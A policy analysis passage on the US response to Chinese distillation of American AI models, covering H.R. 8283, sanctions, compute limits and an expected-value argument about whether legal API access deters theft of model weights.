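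Just Security reports that on 24 April the State Department told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI gave developers the kind of defensive advice Kratsios had promised. It is harder for the White House to get companies to coordinate with each other, because antitrust law makes their lawyers cautious and a memorandum cannot change that law.

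### H.R. 8283

Two Republican representatives, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April. Under the introduced text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a "model extraction attack" means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The distiller must also do at least one of the following:

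- get round access controls, identity checks or regional limits
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

A customer who signs up honestly, pays in full and trains a model against the developer's terms would therefore count as an attacker, though that customer probably breaks no anti-hacking law today. Officials could infer the requests' purpose from their volume and timing, their focus on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Developers already look for similar signals, and legitimate customers can produce most of them.

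The bill protects only closed models with American owners, so it would not cover distillation of gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. It also targets only foreigners, so an American company that distilled a protected model would not fall under it. Companies based in China or Russia are automatically "entities of concern", and any other foreign person becomes one by carrying out an attack.

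It also covers foreign businesses that knowingly sell access to people excluded by a developer's regional rules, as many transfer stations do. A House committee reported that top listings for Claude access on the Chinese shopping site Taobao had 50,000 transactions, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

If the bill became law, the Secretary of State would have 180 days to identify the distillers and account sellers. The Commerce Secretary would report the findings to Congress within another 30 days, and the State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" online. The president could then choose to freeze the listed companies' American assets and ban transactions with them.

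The bill's civil and criminal penalties apply to people who violate those sanctions, not to distillation itself. They come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law under which a wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. The penalties would be a greater risk for an American bank that handled payments for a sanctioned company than for an engineer doing the distillation in Hangzhou.

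The bill also orders a group of agencies to vote on adding distillers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. Read literally, the bill as introduced requires this vote only for attacks after the first assessment is complete, so the campaigns of 2026 would not trigger it. The president could still sanction the companies responsible, and the Commerce Department can already add companies to the list.

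The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced H.R. 8283 on 22 April (Just Security), and the vote was unanimous according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026). In June, Huizenga filed an amendment to attach it to what was apparently the House version of the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Filing an amendment does not mean the House adopted it, and on 15 November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

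In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* listed three chip bills that congressional leaders had approved for the final defence package. H.R. 8283 was not among them, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January.

A milder House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the normal sharing of open models. H.R. 8283 includes its own definition.

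### Sanctions and the Entity List

On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that if Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (quoted by The Straits Times). Suppliers need a licence to send goods, software or technology covered by American export rules to a company on the Entity List, and the government usually refuses to grant one.

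No designation for distillation appears to have followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November. But the allegations against Megaspeed were about supplying restricted chips to China, not copying models.

The legal standard is unlikely to prevent the government from acting. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. The article argues that the published accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meet this test.

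Listing a company might not stop it from distilling. The Commerce Department put Zhipu (Z.AI) on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, nearly a year and a half before the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to it. Listing makes chips and other American products harder to get, but a company can still buy a model's answers through a transfer station. Just Security acknowledges that listed companies have rented chips abroad and set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

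For that reason, the article recommends listing the companies first and escalating if they do not change. The next stage would stop American cloud companies from selling the listed companies computing power for training, and would sanction individual researchers and account resellers. The last stage would block nearly all dealings with the listed companies.

### The limit on overseas computing

American export rules long restricted the shipment of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this, which took effect three days later. Certain overseas data centres now need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China and other restricted places.

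The rule applies to the operators of the data centres. According to VOA, the department said in guidance released on 1 December that some operators already providing these services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The department will decide each request separately, so the rule's effect depends on how many licences it grants.

Limits on computing power affect distillation because a company that has collected millions of answers still has to train a student model on them. The effect depends on the stage of training. At DeepSeek, the later training for R1 and R1-Zero took less than 6% as many GPU hours as the pretraining of V3. A company that loses its rented chips may therefore still manage to fine-tune an existing model on chips it has at home, but would struggle to pretrain a new flagship model.

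Kyle Chan of Brookings expects defences against distillation to slow Chinese developers sooner than limits on computing power do, because losing access to another model's answers mainly hurts post-training. The two measures also reinforce each other to some extent. Distillation lets a developer get more from scarce chips, and good answers are less useful to a company that cannot train a strong base model to learn from them.

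Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to an unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast is for the worst case, and Moonshot has an interest in how Washington judges the rule's effects, but the delay is plausible for a company that relies heavily on data centres abroad.

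Congress may put a similar limit into law. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three chip bills in the defence package, includes provisions added by the White House against remote access to advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A later administration could withdraw the Commerce Department's rule on its own, but it would need Congress to repeal a law. The other two bills cover tracking exported chips and selling chipmaking equipment, so they would affect distillation only by making computing power scarcer.

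### China's position

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at the Chengdu meetings in July, warning that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side vaguely offered to act against such theft, but the offer may commit Beijing to little, because even under American law a model's answers probably have no copyright and ordinary answers are not trade secrets.

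The Chinese government also has reasons to protect distillation. Its industrial policy encourages manufacturers to use distilled models because they are cheaper to run, and The Straits Times reports that Shanghai and Shenzhen have promoted ways to reduce computing requirements. A broad ban on distillation would work against those plans even if no factory used an American model.

Chinese developers seem less sure of their position, since some have asked the industry ministry for guidance on collecting foreign models' answers. Clear rules could restrain them or show which practices the government will defend, but none have appeared publicly.

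A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes Kratsios's memorandum as an escalation of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about China's progress, especially in open models. If Chinese officials share this view, they will probably treat further sanctions as part of the contest over chips rather than as a response to fraudulent accounts.

### The case against new restrictions

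Some critics of H.R. 8283 accept its purpose but object to its definition of an attack. The Center for Data Innovation says existing laws are probably inadequate, but wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) explains that the definition relies too much on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often.

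For example, a Canadian student might use her own Claude account to train a small summarizing tool after reading the permissive part of Anthropic's help page but missing the part that forbids it. She could be an entity of concern under the text as introduced, because she is a foreign person who trained a model against the developer's terms. The government would probably not pursue her, but a cautious university might still stop the project. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which would exclude her but still cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

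Supporters reply that the bill excludes training that the developer permits. Kratsios has also praised "legitimate AI distillation" and limited his complaint to large-scale, covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His distinction is a good one, but the bill's definition does not require an attack to be large or covert.

Under H.R. 8283, a company could be put on a public list without seeing the main evidence against it. Sanctions and Entity List decisions often rest on classified intelligence, and the bill would let the government put its evidence in a classified annex. The State Department would also need a developer's permission to publish its confidential information. As introduced, the bill sets no standard of proof for listing a company and no procedure for removing one. The dating errors in the September advisory make these gaps a practical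 concern. Critics want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

Just Security argues that the bill would improve on current practice because regular reports would put more of the government's reasoning on record and show how much each company depends on distillation. The reports would help if agencies published enough detail for others to check them, but the bill leaves much of that decision to the agencies and the developers.

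Sanctions could also hurt American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed developers. Full blocking sanctions would also create uncertainty for companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Just Security proposes transition periods and general licences to reduce the disruption.

Another objection to the chip bills is that they could push China to replace American hardware with its own. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a writer who voted for strict satellite export controls as a congressman in 1998 recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He fears that chip controls would have the same effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Chan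 also thinks the shift to domestic hardware could make China less vulnerable in the long run, though he expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones first.

Supporters of H.R. 8283 answer that doing nothing leaves distillation profitable. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. This overstates what distillation can do, since the student model also has to be trained. The argument about incentives is stronger, because a distiller loses very little when an account is banned but could lose suppliers and foreign business under sanctions.

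China could retaliate. Just Security considers new export controls on critical minerals the most serious possibility, because Beijing has used them before and the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. The article recommends raising penalties in stages and telling the companies how to get them lifted. Beijing would be more likely to accept such terms if it could see the evidence, which the US government may want to keep secret.

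## Whether legal access makes stealing weights less attractive

Washington and the developers are trying to make distillation costly. A company that can no longer collect answers cheaply may give up, or it may try to steal the weights instead. A common claim about digital piracy is that people steal less when they can get what they want legally. Applied to AI models, it becomes this argument:

1. Convenient legal access reduces piracy when it gives people what they wanted from the pirated copy.
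2. An API gives most would-be thieves of weights what they want.
3. Broad API access therefore reduces weight theft.
4. The same access supplies training data, so copying shifts to distillation, which is harder to police.

Research on piracy supports premise 1 fairly well, but premise 2 is weaker. An API suits ordinary users and, to some extent, rival developers. States are the most capable thieves, and an API offers little to a state that wants to control a model in secret.

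### Evidence from film and television

In December 2007, the American network NBC left Apple's iTunes store after a dispute over prices. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) compared illegal downloads of NBC's shows with those of ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes. It found that NBC's departure raised piracy of its shows by 11.4%, or about 48,000 downloads a day. That was nearly twice the number of NBC episodes iTunes had been selling each day, so some former customers probably pirated more than they used to buy.

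NBC returned in September 2008, but piracy fell by less than it had risen, and the fall was not statistically significant. The researchers think that starting to pirate takes a one-off effort, such as learning the software or getting over moral qualms. Someone who has already made that effort has less reason to go back to buying.

Streaming had a clearer effect. In a later study, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues found a significant drop in piracy of ABC's shows after the network added them to Hulu. Danaher, Smith and Telang put the drop at nearly 25%.

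*The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2017) reports a less encouraging result from a randomized experiment. A telecommunications company gave ten film and television channels, free for 45 days, to households that had used the file-sharing system BitTorrent. On average, these households were just as likely to use BitTorrent as before. Those whose tastes matched the free channels were 18% less likely to use it, and their upload traffic fell by 45%. The researchers concluded that companies would first have to make piracy more costly or inconvenient. That conclusion suits Hollywood's trade association, which gives money to the university programme that partly funded the study, but the random selection of households makes the result itself hard to dismiss.

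Premise 1 therefore holds mainly where the legal product closely matches what the pirate wanted. A film on Hulu is the same as the pirated copy, but API customers can use a model without receiving its weights.

The harm also adds up differently. If nine in ten film pirates start paying, most of the piracy stops. With weights, one successful thief can post the file for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten amateurs each have a 1% chance of stealing a model and one state has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

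1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.8 ≈ 28%

If all ten amateurs stopped because they had legal access, the risk would fall only to 20%. The benefit of legal access therefore depends mostly on whether the most capable thief would also settle for it.

### What users, competitors and states want

Most users want answers, which an API supplies immediately, while running a stolen model requires hardware. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, enough to fill the memory of 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Legal access therefore makes stealing weights less attractive to these users, but very few of them would have stolen anything. It doesn't do so for people whose requests the developer refuses, such as someone who wants help writing malware, or for enthusiasts who want to change the model itself.

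Distillation gives a competitor only part of a model's ability, while stolen weights provide all of it at once. The stolen model would also be a better teacher than any API, because the thief could read the probability of every token and the full reasoning traces, and would have no account that could be banned. The thief could then train a student model whose weights would not match the stolen file. However, a company that sells products abroad has much to lose if someone proves the theft.

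Weights are also less useful for building the next model. For that, a competitor would want the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights. The paper reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Weights can reveal some of these techniques, but API answers reveal few. Broad access therefore leaves competitors with a strong reason to spy on a developer's staff and documents.

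A state may want control, secrecy and a model without safeguards, and a closed model's API provides them poorly. An intelligence service that used Claude to plan an operation would be sending the plan to an American company, which could refuse the request or close the account. The service could avoid this by running stolen weights on its own computers. RAND (2024), an American research organization, estimated that running them would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

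Some state bodies have more modest aims. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a 2024 paper by Xidian University researchers working with a counterterrorism laboratory of China's People's Armed Police. The researchers collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's early InstructGPT model, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and used the results to improve their own model. For a narrow task like this, a state laboratory can use an API much as a company would.

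A state can also get control and secrecy by downloading an open-weight model. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Wildeford and Bearman cite a study that found Russian military developers adapt Qwen and DeepSeek models to run on computers disconnected from the internet. Stolen weights are useful to these militaries only to the extent that they offer something the best open model doesn't.

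This means premise 2 could be true indirectly. If a Chinese company improves an open-weight model by distilling Claude, the Chinese military can download the result and has less reason to steal Claude. The effect is probably weakest for the abilities a state would most want to steal. For example, Anthropic reported no attempts to distill Mythos, so Chinese open models may have gained little of its cybersecurity ability.

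### A worked example

Suppose an actor judges each way of copying by this rule:

net value = *pV* − *c* − *qF*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of succeeding, *c* is the cost, *q* is the chance of punishment and *F* is the penalty. The numbers below are invented and have no particular unit.

| Actor and method | *p* | *V* | *c* | *qF* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor, querying the API | 0.9 | 60 | 5 | 2 | 47 |
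| Competitor, stealing the weights | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | −20 |
| State, querying the API | 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| State, stealing the weights | 0.2 | 400 | 30 | 5 | 45 |

The low penalty for querying reflects Just Security's view that distillers face a "near-zero expected cost". The competitor does best by querying the API, while the state does best by stealing the weights.

If the developer closes its API to everyone, the competitor still doesn't steal, because theft has a negative expected value for it, and the state steals as before. Legal access therefore prevents no thefts in this example. It can prevent a theft only if an actor expects to gain from stealing but would gain more from querying. If the competitor had a 40% chance of stealing the weights, theft would be worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 − 10 = 10, so it would query the model if it had access and steal the weights if it didn't.

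Suppose instead that the API stays open but better defences halve the chance of successful querying:

- competitor: 0.45 × 60 − 5 − 2 = 20
- state: 0.45 × 20 − 5 − 2 = 2

Neither actor changes its method. The competitor would prefer theft only if its chance of success rose from 10% to more than 50%, or if the stolen model were worth more than 500 to it. Making theft free and safe would not be enough, because its expected value would still be only 10 (0.1 × 100). Even if the defences stopped querying completely, the competitor would need more than a 30% chance of success for theft to be worthwhile.

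Strong API defences can therefore push this competitor towards theft only if the weights are poorly guarded. If it had a 40% chance of stealing them, it would switch to theft once its chance of querying successfully fell below about 28%.

The state is harder to deter by offering access. It would prefer the API only if querying were worth about 58 to it, instead of 20, or if better security cut its chance of stealing the weights from 20% to below 11.5%.

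The rule assumes that each actor picks one method, but a state can use both. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes China as pursuing espionage, distillation and ways around chip limits at the same time (*Adversarial Distillation*, June 2026). If the state has already gained 20 from querying, stealing the weights might add the other 380, and theft would still be worth 0.2 × 380 − 30 − 5 = 41. Access replaces theft only when it supplies most of what the thief wanted, or when both methods need the same scarce staff or money.

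Broad access may also make theft easier. RAND notes that a model sold through an API has to be available online, which limits how far the developer can isolate it. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also serve these models, so there may be more places to attack. In the example, each percentage point added to the chance of a successful theft raises the value of attempting it by 4 for the state.

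### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. Meta supplied LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and someone posted it online within about a week. Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

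The LLaMA leak counts somewhat against premise 2. OpenAI began selling cheap API access to ChatGPT's model in the same week, yet many people still downloaded LLaMA because they wanted a model they could run and modify themselves.

Later cases have mostly involved secrets other than weights. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, says a former Google engineer was convicted that January of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets and giving them to China. It also describes a lawsuit in which xAI accused an engineer of taking confidential files to OpenAI.

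In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee for allegedly trying to record conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI staff had found a recorder behind the television in a conference room where executives discussed unreleased research. The conservative outlet PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no sign that the employee improperly accessed or transferred weights, source code or customer information, and that investigators had not established whether anyone directed him. His lawyer told the Journal that the charge concerns illegal recording, not trade secrets or work for a foreign government.

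If the allegation is true, the target was something API customers could not buy, and the motive to obtain it remained even though OpenAI was already selling access to its models widely.

A breach at Anthropic fits premise 2 better. In April 2026, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic offered it to a limited set of organizations, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The group used the model, and the account does not mention stolen weights. If Anthropic had sold Mythos openly, the group might not have needed the contractor's access. But the model had dangerous cybersecurity skills, so opening it to everyone would have been a poor way to prevent the breach.

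None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights by an intruder. Such thefts may be rare, or they may go unreported, since a state that stole a model would keep it secret and the developer might not notice or disclose it. Cases involving insiders who leave evidence or people who post weights online are much easier to count.

### How well developers guard their weights

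RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts. It describes 38 ways to attack a model's weights and sets out five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The lowest level stops amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

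Developers do not publish their levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The speaker associated level 3 with insider threats and more advanced cybercrime. If this one person's guess is about right, most developers could not reliably keep out a major state that made them a priority. Former officials told the US House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

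The think tank IFP published a proposal for a national effort to reach the highest security level, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafted a first standard for data centres. RAND's 2026 follow-up, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, listed 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights. Weights are large files that a company can keep on a few secured servers, but insights are also in documents, messages and people's heads. The experts consulted for that study thought recruiting insiders and exploiting careless conversations were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

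### Whether attackers have switched methods

No public case from 2025 or 2026 shows an attacker giving up weight theft for distillation, or turning to weight theft after losing API access. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument predict such shifts, so they remain untested.

In the reported switches, companies changed which models they distilled from but kept distilling. Moonshot, for example, allegedly moved from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to Google's and Meta's.

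Just Security describes distillation as another workaround for American chip controls, after smuggling chips and renting them abroad. If so, restrictions on one input pushed companies towards another. But Chinese developers also had ordinary commercial reasons to distill, as American developers do, and they kept looking for chips while distilling.

CNAS notes that American developers have spent heavily on protecting their weights and that distillation gets around this protection. Chinese companies would probably have chosen distillation even if the weights had been poorly guarded, because it is so cheap.

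The companies accused most often did not have broad legal access and, according to Anthropic, used resellers instead. Their conduct suggests that querying remains more attractive than theft when a ban is poorly enforced, as in the worked example. It provides little evidence about what they would have done with ordinary accounts, or with no access at all.

American companies provide a closer test because they can buy access legally. Musk's courtroom admission about xAI suggests that legal access does not stop a competitor from distilling a model, even though a customer account does not include permission to train on the model's answers.

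A better test would copy the iTunes study. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries it does not support, including China. If OpenAI and other developers published the number of attempts to steal their weights before and after that date, researchers could check whether the number changed. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the block led to more attempted thefts.

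### Lifting regional limits

If Anthropic and OpenAI sold their models in China, many ordinary customers of transfer stations would have a legal alternative. This could make the remaining distillers easier to find. If a station served 950 programmers and 50 distillers, and 760 of the programmers left for official accounts, the distillers' share of its customers would rise from 5% to 21%. The developers would also gain revenue and know more about who was using their models.

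The change might be slower than this suggests. Chinese programmers who use transfer stations have already learned how, like the viewers who kept pirating NBC's shows after the network returned to iTunes. Price is another obstacle, since a shared subscription can cost much less than official API access. Godinho de Matos and colleagues estimated that the households they studied would pay at most $3.25 a month for a legal catalogue the size of Netflix's.

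Distillers would have less reason to change their behaviour. They could stop lying about their location, but developers would still forbid them to train rival models, so they would still need to hide what they were doing. A company that Anthropic banned for distillation would go back to a transfer station. Lifting the limits would therefore reduce unauthorized use more than unauthorized distillation.

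Legal access could even increase distillation by making large numbers of answers easier to buy. Whether it did would depend on how many distillers developers could identify once they had real names and payment details. Wildeford and Bearman favour identity checks for API customers, but they want developers to combine them with stricter regional enforcement and lawsuits against resellers.

Developers may not be free to offer legal access. Anthropic says it limits access for national security reasons, which go beyond copying. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the US government increasingly treats access to frontier models as a security matter, while developers still set their own rules case by case. The Chinese government would also have to let the services operate.

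### Selling the right to train

A developer could grant the missing permission by selling training data under a licence. Some developers already offer a limited version of this. Wildeford and Bearman mention official distillation services at OpenAI and Google Cloud, but these help a customer make a cheaper model for its own tasks and do not give a competitor the right to build a rival.

A licence sold to a competitor would go beyond the kinds of authorized distillation the Frontier Model Forum lists. The developer could supply full reasoning traces, check the buyer's identity and require safeguards in the distilled model. The buyer would get better data and no longer need thousands of false accounts.

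The main difficulty is agreeing on a price. In the worked example, unauthorized querying is worth 47 to the competitor. If licensed data, including full traces, were worth 80 to it, it would pay less than 33 for the licence. The two could not agree if the developer needed at least 50 to make up for business lost to a stronger rival. If better defences cut the value of querying to 20, the competitor would pay up to 60, making a deal possible. Licensing therefore works best alongside defences, much as Godinho de Matos and colleagues concluded about legal video and piracy.

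Licences would be easier to sell to companies that do not compete with the developer. A firm that wants to train a small summarizer on Claude's answers could pay a modest fee instead of interpreting Anthropic's conflicting help page. This would help honest customers, but they are not the ones accused of running the large campaigns.

Open-weight models already offer something like a free licence. Thinking Machines openly used Kimi K2.5 as a teacher, and Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says other Western laboratories also train on Chinese models' outputs. Sequoia is an investor with its own interests in the industry, but its account suggests developers will use a permitted teacher when a good one is available. The accused Chinese companies could also use open models, including one another's, but allegedly still went to great trouble to get Claude's answers, so a legal teacher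 is unlikely to replace a forbidden one that is clearly better.

Selling to those companies would also undercut US policy, which aims to keep American models' abilities out of Chinese models. A licence to train a rival model is more realistic between American companies or with developers in allied countries.

### Whether tighter APIs would encourage theft

A competitor that loses access to Claude's answers has easier options than stealing weights. It can distill another model, pay experts to write examples or rely more on its own reinforcement learning. It can also hire a rival's engineers, either legally or to obtain secrets from them. Of the illegal options, stealing insights looks more likely than stealing weights, because a few conversations or documents can be enough to convey an insight, and insights also help with future models.

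A state that wants a secret, unrestricted model already has a reason to steal one, so losing its own API access would change little. But if tighter API restrictions lead Chinese developers to distill less and their open-weight models fall further behind, an American model's weights become more valuable to the Chinese government. In the worked example, raising that value from 400 to 500 would increase the net value of theft from 45 to 65.

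Developers can offset this by guarding the weights better. If stronger security cut the state's chance of success from 20% to 5%, theft would be worth 0.05 × 500 − 30 − 5 = −10, even at the higher value. That would require protection against the most capable attackers. Judging by the FAR.AI speaker's estimate, most developers do not yet have it.
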